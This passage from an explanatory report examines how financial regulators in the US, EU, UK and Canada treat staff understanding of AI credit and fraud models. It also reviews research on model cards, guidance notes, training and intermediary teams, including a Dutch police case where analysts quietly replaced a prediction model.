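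The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. Despite the name, the framework also applies to systems that do not outperform people. It covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and it is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the others.

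The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure might have worse consequences, however simple or advanced the technology is. A basic rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The same reasoning applies to human review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines two forms of it. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as when a loan officer signs off every recommendation. With a "human on the loop", someone actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, as when an analyst watches a system block suspicious card payments and can stop it. How much human involvement a bank needs may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, the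 volume of decisions and how easily the bank can reverse them. A bank might have a person approve every mortgage refusal but only monitor card blocks, which a phone call can undo.

The phrase "practical ability" is useful because an analyst with 400 alerts to clear in a day may have the authority to intervene but no time to work out when she should. Neither definition, as Morrison Foerster gives it, covers what the reviewer should know about the system. The framework suggests that a bank may document what a system is not designed to do and when a person may need to review its work. Staff would benefit from knowing both, if the document reached them. But the framework lists things for examiners to consider and places no requirements on banks.

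### What the EU's AI Act will require for credit scoring

The AI Act is binding law, and it goes into much more detail about the people who use a system. It classes AI systems intended to assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. A loan officer's credit model is therefore high-risk if it assesses people rather than companies. The protections below don't apply to a fraud analyst's alert system unless it falls into another high-risk category.

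Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to the deployer. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A warning about applicants on parental leave would belong here. The instructions must also cover any features that help to explain the output.

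But the deployer is the bank. The definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* describe a deployer as the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, and instructions for use as information that the provider gives the deployer. A software company could meet this duty by sending its instructions to the bank's head office, even if no loan officer ever saw them. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so the instructions might go only from one department to another.

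Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

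Because overseers must have "authority", the German front-desk advisers, who had no power to decide, could not fill this role, though the risk analysts might. The duty covers only the staff the bank assigns to oversight. A bank could therefore train a central team of ten as overseers and give 2,000 loan officers much less training, provided that the ten can really oversee the system.

The Act also calls for staff to be aware of automation bias, but it does not require evidence that this awareness makes any difference. An officer can pass a course on the subject and still accept every recommendation. The law requires the conditions for good oversight, such as training and the power to override, and a regulator can check that these exist. It does not require the bank to measure how often overseers catch a wrong output.

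### The 2026 amendments to the Act

Article 4 applies far more widely, to everyone who provides or deploys an AI system. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

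AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) says that, under the new wording, an employer need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence. This shifts the duty from achieving a result towards making an effort. The duty may be only slightly weaker in practice, because the original already included the qualifier "to their best extent". The Act also defines AI literacy broadly, as the knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities and risks. A general course on AI could contribute to that without mentioning the credit model the officer uses.

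The amended Article 4 was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules for credit scoring, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026).

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a system which meets these standards complies with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management for providers, and the rest were still in development. For now, a bank must work out from the Act itself how transparent a system has to be.

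### The UK and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors rely on broad principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (supervisory statement SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The principles cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and limit the damage when a model performs badly. Each bank names a senior manager to take overall responsibility.

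The UK regulator expects documentation detailed enough for an independent person with relevant expertise to understand how the model works and what its limitations are, a description that fits a validator better than a loan officer. The American agencies' 2011 wording, "parties unfamiliar with a model", was broad enough to include a loan officer. The UK principles help loan officers more indirectly. A bank may consider how explainable a model is when rating its complexity, so an opaque model can receive closer scrutiny before loan officers use it.

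Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Controls depend on a model's risk rating and apply from its design to its retirement. One of the intended outcomes is that the institution understands and manages model risk well across the enterprise. This is a more ambitious aim than supplying documents, but it applies to the institution as a whole, so a bank with an excellent risk department could claim to meet it even if its branch staff didn't understand the models.

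| Regime | Is information supplied? | Do staff understand it? | Do decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 to April 2026 | Expected, including known problems | Expected of decision makers | Partly, through override results |
| US, from April 2026 | Encouraged | Encouraged, with no check | Not asked |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring from December 2027 | Required | Overseers must be competent and trained | Not asked |
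| UK SS1/23 | Expected, mainly for expert readers | Expected mainly of those who manage model risk | Not asked directly |
| Canada E-23, from May 2027 | Expected, according to risk | Expected of the institution | Not asked directly |

### Principles, prescription and paperwork

Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe explanations in detail. A fraud analyst with 30 seconds for an alert needs a different explanation from a mortgage officer with an hour for a file. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies argue that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. Detailed rules can also commit banks to a bad method. If a regulator had required every bank to show its officers Shapley values, many officers would now be misreading the numbers. Complying with detailed rules also costs money, which burdens small banks most. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock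 and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for imposing excessive requirements on high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly provided more time.

*Managing explanations*, the paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on model risk, and that much of it did not mention explainability. Banks had to infer a requirement for explainability from provisions on governance, documentation, validation and monitoring. They may struggle to meet those provisions with complex AI models, particularly when a third party supplies them. The paper suggests that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks assess the risks and put safeguards in place. That could be sensible for the bank as a whole, but the officer will have less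 information for judging a recommendation that looks odd, so the safeguards become more important.

Banks and supervisors may also mean different things by an explanation. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands about consumer credit, credit risk and anti-money laundering. The two sides differed on how much the explanation of an AI system should cover. The paper recommends separating the explanation of the model from that of the wider system around it. In a loan decision, explaining the model would cover why the score is 14%. Explaining the system would also cover who set the cut-off at 10%, where the income figure came from and who may override the result. The study was small and exploratory, and it took place before the AI Act became law. The distinction still matters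 in practice, because a bank could think explaining the model was enough when its supervisor also expected an explanation of how staff used it.

The main objection to all these regimes is that a bank can comply by producing documents. Documents appeal to both banks and examiners because they are easy to produce and inspect. Suppose a bank gives its officers a 60-page manual, with the warning about parental leave on page 41, and files a record for the examiner that each officer opened it. The bank can then prove that it supplied the information, even though its officers go on declining the same applicants.

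A rule specifying the manual's contents would make the manual longer but would not necessarily help. A supervisor could let the bank choose the format and ask for evidence of its effect. An examiner could ask ten loan officers which applicants the model tends to get wrong, or give them a few old files with known errors and see how many they catch. The bank could add its record of overrides and how those loans turned out. In 2011, the American agencies asked for something close to this record without prescribing what banks' explanations should look like.

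## Written guidance and training for model users

A bank that puts its warning about parental leave on page 41 of a manual has chosen a poor format. Researchers have designed several others, some for experts and some for people deciding individual cases. A loan officer who gets the wrong kind may have a lot of accurate information that she cannot use.

### What the documents contain

A user manual covers which screen to open, what each field means and which steps to follow, but it may contain very little about when the model is wrong.

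Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses, the data behind it, its performance for different groups of people, and any ethical concerns and caveats. The breakdown by group matters most for oversight, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group, such as applicants on parental leave.

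IBM's FactSheets are meant for buyers of AI services. Arnold and colleagues (2019) based them on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. The supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. This helps a bank decide whether to buy a credit model, but is little use to an officer deciding whether to approve a £6,000 loan.

The Model Facts label comes closer to what the officer needs. Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed it for clinicians in 2020, using a sepsis prediction model as the example. It fits on one page, like the label on a medicine, and includes directions for use and warnings about when not to rely on the model. The instructions for use that the EU's AI Act will require contain similar information, but the provider has to give them only to the bank. On-screen notes are shorter still, often a sentence beside the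 score, and have the advantage of being visible when the officer decides.

Validators and loan officers need different things on the same subjects.

| Subject | Document for a validator | Document for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ranking and calibration results on loans kept out of the training | What a score of 14% means in numbers of borrowers |
| Weak spots | Error rates for every group tested, with sample sizes | The few groups she will meet whose scores are often wrong |
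| Data | Sources, dates, exclusions and missing values | Important facts that the model never receives |
| Method | Algorithm, settings and code version | Usually nothing |
| Changes | Full version history | Any change that affects her decisions |

### What users want to know first

Cai and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, about an AI tool for prostate cancer. The doctors wanted reasons for individual outputs, but before they started using the tool, they also wanted to know its known strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do best, and whether it tended to be stricter or more lenient than they were. The interviews show what doctors asked for, which may not be what would improve their diagnoses.

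*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) draws on this work for a "human-AI card", which it describes as the bare minimum people should know before working with a model. The card lists the model's inputs, outputs, training data and objective. Unlike most such documents, it also compares the model's accuracy with that of people working alone.

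A model card for a system that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs reported average accuracy of 78% for the model and 72% for people. The model was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four, a difference users can consider when deciding whether to rely on it. A bank could make the same comparison for loans if it first measured how well its officers judge old files without the model, but only for applicants it had approved.

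### A half-page note for the loan officer

The left-hand column below is a complete guidance note for the officer with the 14% score. The fault, the telephone extension and the dates are invented.

| The note | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| This score estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan under £10,000 will default. Do not use it for business loans. | Even a sound model can do damage if staff use it for the wrong cases. |
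| A score of 14% means that about 14 in 100 such applicants default and 86 repay. | She might otherwise read "14%, decline" as advice with a 14% chance of being right. The bank can include this line only while its checks show that the scores are calibrated. |
| We decline above 10% because one default costs as much as nine good loans earn. | "Decline" is a business rule, and many of the people it turns away would have repaid. |
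| "Low income: +5 points" is that fact's share of the score. A change in income could move the score by more or less than 5. | Staff can easily mistake a Shapley value for the effect of changing the fact. |
| Scores are often too high for applicants on parental leave, because the model treats their reduced pay as permanent. | She gets a specific ground for doubt. The reason helps her see that it does not apply to everyone with a low income. |
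| Consider approving if you have written proof of the return date and salary, and the applicant can afford the loan on that salary. | Overrides help only if they fall mainly on wrong recommendations, so she needs evidence that the model lacked. A good impression is not enough. |
| Record your reason in one line. Overrides do not count against your daily target. | Developers need the reasons to find and fix the fault. Managers must change the target before the bank can print this. |
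| If you are unsure, ring the credit model desk on extension 4410 before deciding. | Half a page can't cover every case. |
| Checked 1 November 2026. Do not use after 1 February 2027. | She can tell whether the advice is still current. |

The note leaves out the algorithm, the training data and the model's overall accuracy. Reading that the model is "90% accurate" gives an officer a reason to follow it but doesn't help them identify the 10% of cases it gets wrong. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh et al., 2020) similarly recommends giving people selected, relevant information rather than more information, to avoid over-reliance.

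### What people remember from a tutorial

Experiments provide little evidence on whether busy staff would read such a note, because researchers usually make sure that participants see the material. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested tutorials on 1,440 people recruited online. They prevented participants from leaving the guidelines for 30 seconds and disqualified anyone who failed the attention checks. They had added some of these checks because a few people in their pilot skipped the instructions and misunderstood the task.

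The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes by paid writers. A simple model classified about 86% of the reviews correctly, and the researchers turned the patterns it used into guidelines and worked examples. In the pilot, 16 engineering students thought aloud as they judged reviews. All eight who had received guidelines remembered and applied a few rules, but some complained that there were too many to memorise and asked for them to stay on the screen.

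Examples without reasons worked less well. All 12 students who saw them were confused about why the model treated certain words as signs of a fake, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One such word was "Chicago". Treating it as a sign of a fake would mislead anyone judging reviews of New York hotels, where a mention of Chicago might be a genuine comparison. A loan officer who memorises that the score is too high for people on parental leave, without knowing why, could make a similar mistake, such as approving someone who does not plan to return to work.

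In the first large experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each. Those who had taken one of five tutorials got about 60% right. All five groups did better than the group with no training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group given written guidelines and the group given randomly chosen examples. About 74% of people called the tutorials useful. The figure reached 90% for the tutorial that combined guidelines with selected examples, although it did no better than the rest. A bank that judges its training by a satisfaction survey could easily overestimate how well the training works.

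Help during the task improved accuracy more than training beforehand. In the second experiment everyone took the combined tutorial, and some people then saw words highlighted in green if they suggested a genuine review or red if they suggested a fake one. Their accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not clearly improve it further, even though people who saw the model's answers could have scored about 86% by copying them. A third experiment confirmed that training helped when combined with highlights. Highlights from the simple model also helped people more than those from a more accurate but more complex one.

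### Lessons on where a model fails

Those tutorials mostly taught people how to do the task, while Mozannar and colleagues taught people when to rely on the model, which is closer to what a loan officer has to learn. Their software searched earlier decisions for groups of similar cases in which people had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the model. A language model then described each group in words, such as "uncongested highways at night".

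Each group of cases became a short lesson. A person judged one case from the group with the model's output on the screen, then learned whether they and the model had been right. Next they saw the group's description and how accurate people and the model were on it, and were told whether to use or ignore the model there. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested these lessons on the traffic-light photographs, with about 50 people in each condition, and on multiple-choice exam questions. Everyone received the card. Some also took the lessons, and some saw on-screen advice to use or ignore the model whenever a case fell into one of the groups.

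| Who decided | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the photographs, the lessons cut errors from about 228 to 174 per 1,000, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. Lessons that used an older method to find the groups, and didn't describe them, produced a smaller gain that could have been chance. This suggests people benefited from learning about the groups as well as from practice.

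The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The model was far better than people at these, and its one-sentence explanations often included a warning that the answer was uncertain, so people may already have had a good idea of when to doubt it. The card also seems to have helped little without the lessons. On the photographs, people who had both the model and the card did no better than people working alone, although no group had the model without the card.

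*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines short lessons on machine learning for lay users. The lessons made people who were already good at the task less likely to over-rely on the model for cases unlike its training data, but did little for people who were bad at it. This makes sense, because someone who learns that a model may be wrong still needs to be able to find a better answer. New loan officers may therefore need training in credit judgement before a lesson about the model can help them.

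*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper associated with the European Union's data protection supervisor, recommends that training include some cases in which the system was wrong. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training were less inclined to trust automation blindly. It also recommends teaching staff what their review is for, how to override the system and which kind of error matters more.

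A bank could follow this advice by training loan officers on a dozen old files. Some would cover applicants on parental leave whose risk the model had overestimated and who repaid. Others would cover low-income applicants whose risk the model had scored correctly, so that officers also learned when not to override it. The bank would have to choose all the files from loans it had approved.

### Recent tests of help on the screen

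Two studies from 2025 tested help that people saw while making decisions, and reached different conclusions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model wrote an analysis to accompany the recommendation. People who read it were no more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation, and there was no significant change in over-reliance or under-reliance. This held for both kinds of task in the study, and whether people saw the analysis all at once or in stages.

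*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids and had better results with simply showing the model's confidence in each answer. People who saw this followed the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written explanations left people relying on the model about as much as before, and the researchers warned that asking users questions could overload them. All the participants had already worked with the model without these aids, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

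Showing people a model's confidence does not always stop them from following its wrong recommendations. Suresh and colleagues found that people did so even when they could usually do the task alone, saw that the model had very low confidence, and knew enough to understand what that meant. They still rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The scenarios were online and had no real consequences, so a loan officer at work might be more careful or more rushed.

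These results suggest that a bank should keep on-screen help short and specific. A paragraph of analysis for every application takes time to read, and it made no measurable difference in the one direct test here. A calibrated default probability already gives some of the information a confidence figure would, because a score just above the 10% cut-off indicates a closer decision than a score of 60%. But it does not reveal a fault like the one with parental leave, where the model can give a precise-looking score that is far off.

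### Explanation Cards

Guidance about a model does not help if the officer misreads the explanation on her screen. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a card that accompanies each explanation and states what a reader may and may not conclude from it. The aim is to make the provider, who can run the model and check, responsible for working out the limits of a Shapley value, because users can't be expected to know them.

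In one example, a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account is declined for a loan. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be fine and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people like her. The explanation doesn't support these assumptions, and with a complicated model any of them could be false.

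The provider can test them. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant with facts x, where a score of at least t means approval. The counterfactual is stable if there are lower and upper limits, l and u, on either side of it such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

The applicant can miss the suggested figures a little, or change in other ways within the limits, and still be approved. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no such region, either around the suggested figures or around the applicant's present ones, gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. The region could also be too small to be useful in practice, so the card has to include its size.

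The example card is based on a small decision tree trained on old German loan data. The applicant has no savings and would need 100 Deutschmarks in savings to be approved. According to the card, any higher amount would also be enough as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision. A loan officer could use the card to avoid promising an applicant an approval that the model will not give.

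The card for Shapley values is harder to read. In the example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a value of −0.22 for heart disease, while the value is about zero for patients of 53. The doctor cannot infer from this that the model would give the same patient a higher risk at 53, because changing the age may also change the contributions of other facts. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

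The software therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can roughly read the effect of age from the Shapley values when the band between these changes is narrow, but not when it is wide. In the earlier loan example, where high debt had a Shapley value of 12 points, a card covering applicants with and without missed payments would show a band from 6 to 18, so the officer would know not to assume that reducing an applicant's debt would change the prediction by 12 points.

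The error from using a simple sum of separate effects also has a mathematical limit. If each fact's Shapley value depends almost entirely on that fact, with the other facts adding a variance of at most ε, the sum matches a model with d facts to within a mean squared error of d²ε. This limit rises quickly as facts are added. With 20 facts and a leftover standard deviation of one percentage point in each Shapley value, it allows a typical error of up to 20 percentage points. The real error may be far smaller, and the provider can measure it directly.

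Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers meet the AI Act's transparency rules. Software can also produce the cards from fixed templates, which avoids the invented reasons that weaker language models add. But the researchers have left user testing of the cards to future work. They acknowledge that the Shapley card is technical and hope someone will develop a simpler one. A doctor might ignore the band, as the people in *Misplaced Trust* ignored low confidence.

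Even a card that everyone understands can only prevent an officer from misreading the explanation. She would still need the guidance note to learn that the model overestimates risk during parental leave.

### Out of date, out of sight and unable to answer

Written guidance goes out of date when banks retrain models or move cut-offs, and an outdated warning can be worse than none. Suppose a model gives some applicants on parental leave a 14% risk of default when only 7% of them default, and a note warns loan officers about this. Approving one of these applicants earns the bank £180 on average, using the earlier figures of a £600 gain on a good loan and a £5,400 loss on a default. If the developers then fix the fault, applicants on parental leave who still score 14% do default at that rate, and each approval loses £240 on average. Officers who still follow the note will be overriding correct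 recommendations.

An expiry date helps only if someone is responsible for checking the note before it expires. The bank can require that person to confirm that the note matches each new version of the model before that version goes live. It can also fill in the cut-off and default rates automatically from its monitoring data. Automatic monitoring can detect that the warning about parental leave has become wrong only if someone has set it up to keep measuring that group.

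Guidance can also be out of sight when the officer needs it. One remedy is to show the warning on her screen only when the file mentions parental leave. Mozannar and colleagues tested similar on-screen advice and found no clear improvement on the photographs. On the exam questions, people who saw the advice without having taken the lessons scored about five points lower than people without it, though that drop could have been chance, and took six seconds longer per question. But their advice told people to use or ignore the model. A prompt to check a particular fact, such as the date of return to work, might do better, because the officer could see for herself whether it applied. A bank could test this by showing the prompt in half of its branches and comparing how the approved loans turn out.

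The hardest weakness of written guidance to fix is that staff can't ask it questions. Suppose the next applicant is on long-term sick leave and his pay has also fallen, perhaps temporarily. The officer wonders whether the warning about parental leave applies to him. It might, if the model treats all reduced pay alike, but the old loan records might show that people on sick leave do default more often. Adding a line for every such case would soon turn the half page back into a manual. A chatbot that has only the guidance note would have to guess. Someone who can run the model and look up the old loans could find out, provided that the bank has assigned such a person to answer extension 4410.

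## Teams that explain a model to the people who use it

A loan officer might call the team about an applicant on sick leave whose predicted chance of default is 14%, above the 10% cut-off. The team could run the model again with the applicant's full salary in place of his sick pay. If the score drops to 8%, the reduced pay explains why the model recommended declining him. To check whether the 14% is accurate, the team would have to look up earlier borrowers who were on sick leave and scored around 14%. If 27 out of 200 defaulted, the rate is 13.5%, so the score looks about right and the officer should not discount it because of the sick leave. The team should also tell the officer that, with only 200 borrowers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 19%.

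An explanation team can be as small as two people who also have other duties. Besides answering users' questions about the model, some teams pass on only the outputs that seem to deserve attention and report users' complaints to the developers.

### Who can do the explaining

Developers can explain their own model. They can run it and test a suggested reason for a score, but they may know little about lending, and they usually want people to use what they have built. A bank can instead set up a unit that works with both developers and users, or train a few loan officers to help the rest. The trained officers know what a colleague with only a few minutes needs to hear, but they can explain a high score only if the developers have given them a way to find the reason.

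Researchers who study organisations call people in such positions knowledge brokers. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the Dutch police, reviews the theory. A knowledge broker gathers knowledge from one group and passes it to another that has little contact with the first. If the two groups share a vocabulary, the broker only has to pass the information on. If the same words or numbers mean different things to them, the broker has to translate, as when a loan officer reads log-odds as percentage points. Translation is not enough if the groups' interests conflict. For example, a loan officer with a sales target may fully understand a "decline" and still not want to accept it.

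A broker translates knowledge in two steps, first putting it into words that make sense outside its original setting and then fitting those words to the listener's work. Waardenburg uses the opening of Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, "Aujourd'hui, maman est morte", to show how the first step can fail. The usual English version, "Mother died today", loses the affection in "maman" and moves "today" to the end, although time matters a great deal to Camus. A good translator has to know both the source and the audience well.

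Even the developers of a machine-learning model may be unable to say why it gave a particular score. Someone who has to explain the score to staff can then admit they don't know, look for other evidence about the case, or make up a reason that sounds right. Case studies from a lender, a police force and a hospital show people doing all three.

### A lender's developers and its lawyers

Jiang and Senge (2021) describe the case closest to a bank's credit model in *On Two XAI Cultures*. One of them spent eight months as an intern in the consumer lending unit of an unnamed US financial services firm. The unit's machine-learning team of more than 12 researchers, data scientists and engineers had built a model to approve or deny applications for lines of credit, and had to explain it to the firm's compliance and legal staff.

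None of those staff had a scientific or technical background, and all but two had postgraduate law degrees. They knew what outliers and standard deviations were, but not the formulas. Jiang and Senge thought readers like these could follow a single decision tree or a list of the most important facts in a simple statistical model. The standard charts of SHAP values would have taken a lot of teaching.

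In each round of development, the compliance and legal staff received documents that listed the facts the model used, ranked them by importance and gave simplified versions of LIME, Shapley values and other techniques. The documents also summarized possible bias using disparate impact, a measure lawyers already knew. In Jiang and Senge's invented example, the model approves 7.2% of applicants in a baseline group and 6.2% in a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 0.87, so applicants in the protected group are 13% less likely to get credit. Lenders are not allowed to collect data on race or gender for this purpose, so the developers had to infer each applicant's group from outside sources.

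The reviewers also received a list of "corner cases" from tests on past applications. Some were chosen at random, and others were cases in which a team that reviewed credit decisions by hand had overturned the result. The overturned decisions showed where experienced staff disagreed with the model, and the random ones made it harder for the developers to show only cases the model handled well.

If the reviewers thought one of the facts was a legal risk, or that the model disadvantaged a protected group, the developers had to fix the problem. They used the full technical methods to find the cause, changed the model and tested it. Then they prepared new simplified explanations, and the reviewers began again. The power to send a model back, which most loan officers lack, gave the reviewers a reason to study the explanations closely and the developers a reason to make them clear.

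A weakness of the arrangement was that the developers who decided how to simplify the explanations also had good reason to want the model accepted. Their top priority was a model that approved more people and produced fewer defaults than the existing rules. A developer can leave out an awkward detail in good faith because it seems too technical, and a reviewer who needs help with every chart is unlikely to notice the omission. Wilson's warning that providers may choose whichever explanation method best hides a bias applies within a firm too. A bank could reduce the risk by having its independent validators pick the test cases and check the simplified charts against the full ones.

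Jiang and Senge describe the deployment as successful, but they did not measure whether the reviewers made better decisions or how well the reviewers understood the model. The team worked partly through documents, so it is hard to tell how much the conversations added. The audience was also favourable, because a lawyer whose job is to examine the model can spend far longer on an explanation than a loan officer with a queue of files.

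### The Dutch police and their crime map

The Dutch police used an intermediary unit to explain a model to its users, but over time the unit's members stopped explaining the model and replaced it. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, followed the unit for 31 months, until April 2019, and Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing its members. They were intelligence officers, about 15 of them at a police station in a large city. They had previously searched databases for their colleagues, a low-status job that required no special knowledge of technology or police work.

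The model, the Crime Anticipation System, divided the country into small squares and estimated the chance of burglary, car theft and other common crimes in each. It used 47 facts about each square, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. A map showed the riskiest squares in darker colours. After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy recommended that intelligence officers explain the predictions to the managers who decided where to send patrols. The data scientists who built the model agreed. They thought the intelligence officers could find the causes of a prediction in police records without understanding how the model produced it.

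At first the intelligence officers simply passed the predictions on. Every week they clicked through 168 combinations of time and crime type and typed the results into a list. They were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed the managers knew what the map was based on. The managers didn't, and they found the lists too long and vague to use.

To interpret the predictions, the intelligence officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each one. They received only a list of the model's variables, which didn't show which ones mattered for a given square. This made it hard to give advice. One officer explained that if a square was dark because of past burglaries, the police could send a patrol, but if it was dark because wealthy people lived there, they would do better to warn residents to improve their locks.

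Waardenburg attributes the failure to the opacity of machine learning. But the model was a logistic regression, which is relatively easy to interpret, and anyone with access to its weights could have listed the largest contributions to a square's score. One intelligence officer said that even a "top three" would help, and the data scientists could probably have supplied it. Much of the problem seems to have been organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and believed that the officers did not need technical details. A top three would still have met only part of the need, because the managers wanted to know why burglars would choose a particular street, and that cannot be learned from the weights of a model trained on old records.

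The intelligence officers looked for reasons elsewhere, asking local police about the houses and street lighting and searching past crime reports. They then added notes such as "mainly student houses" or "outdated locks" to the predictions. These notes gave useful facts about the area, but the officers could not tell whether those facts had anything to do with the score, much like a language model that has to explain a credit decision without seeing the attributions.

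Some of the additions were riskier. The police had left data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the managers wanted more concrete advice and encouraged the intelligence officers to name suspects. The officers began adding people who had been active in the area before, sometimes with a photograph. In trying to explain the model, they had undone one of its safeguards, because a patrol given a prediction about a place could now be led to suspect a person the model had never assessed.

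The managers were pleased and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the model, but no one compared the area with similar ones, and Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime anyway.

### From explaining the model to replacing it

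The intelligence officers were losing faith in the model. They had noticed that it predicted many burglaries in the morning. When residents are out all day, a burglary report gives a range of times, such as 8 am to 6 pm, and they thought the model was counting the start of the range as the time of the crime. They suggested a different method, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only one with scientific proof. Another intelligence officer reported that the model was predicting thefts from cars in a place where cars were not allowed, but a data scientist replied that it was a parking area.

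Eventually the intelligence officers had their local IT desk build a simple tool in Excel. It used no machine learning and estimated the times of past crimes from the full time range given in each report, so the officers could see how it reached its results. They decided for themselves where the problems were, sometimes checked their conclusions against the map, and presented their advice on a single slide that cited no source. The managers often looked at their phones during the presentations but usually followed the advice.

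The managers did not know that the advice no longer came from the model. The head of intelligence had told his staff not to bother managers with the choice of tools, and the managers had shown no interest in hearing about it. One had cut off an earlier explanation with "You lost me at http." The data scientists didn't know either, and still believed that the intelligence officers were making the model's predictions useful.

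The replacement may have been an improvement. The intelligence officers knew the area, and their point about burglary times was reasonable. But the study did not compare their advice with the model's predictions, so it can't show whether they were rejecting bad outputs or good ones. The secrecy harmed oversight more than the substitution did. When a bank's loan officers override a model, they normally leave a record that someone can examine. Here the people who knew most about the model's faults had abandoned it, and nobody with the authority to fix or withdraw it found out. Nobody tested the replacement method either.

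Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on what brokers may do and monitoring them closely so that translation doesn't turn into substitution. She also advises bringing developers and users together during development. That might have helped with the burglary times, since the data scientists would have had to discuss the problem face to face with people who read the reports.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

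Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had the narrower job of relaying a model's alerts about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death if not treated in time. The model, Sepsis Watch, was in use from November 2018 and estimated each emergency patient's risk every hour. An earlier warning system had sent messages straight to the staff treating the patients. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the messages.

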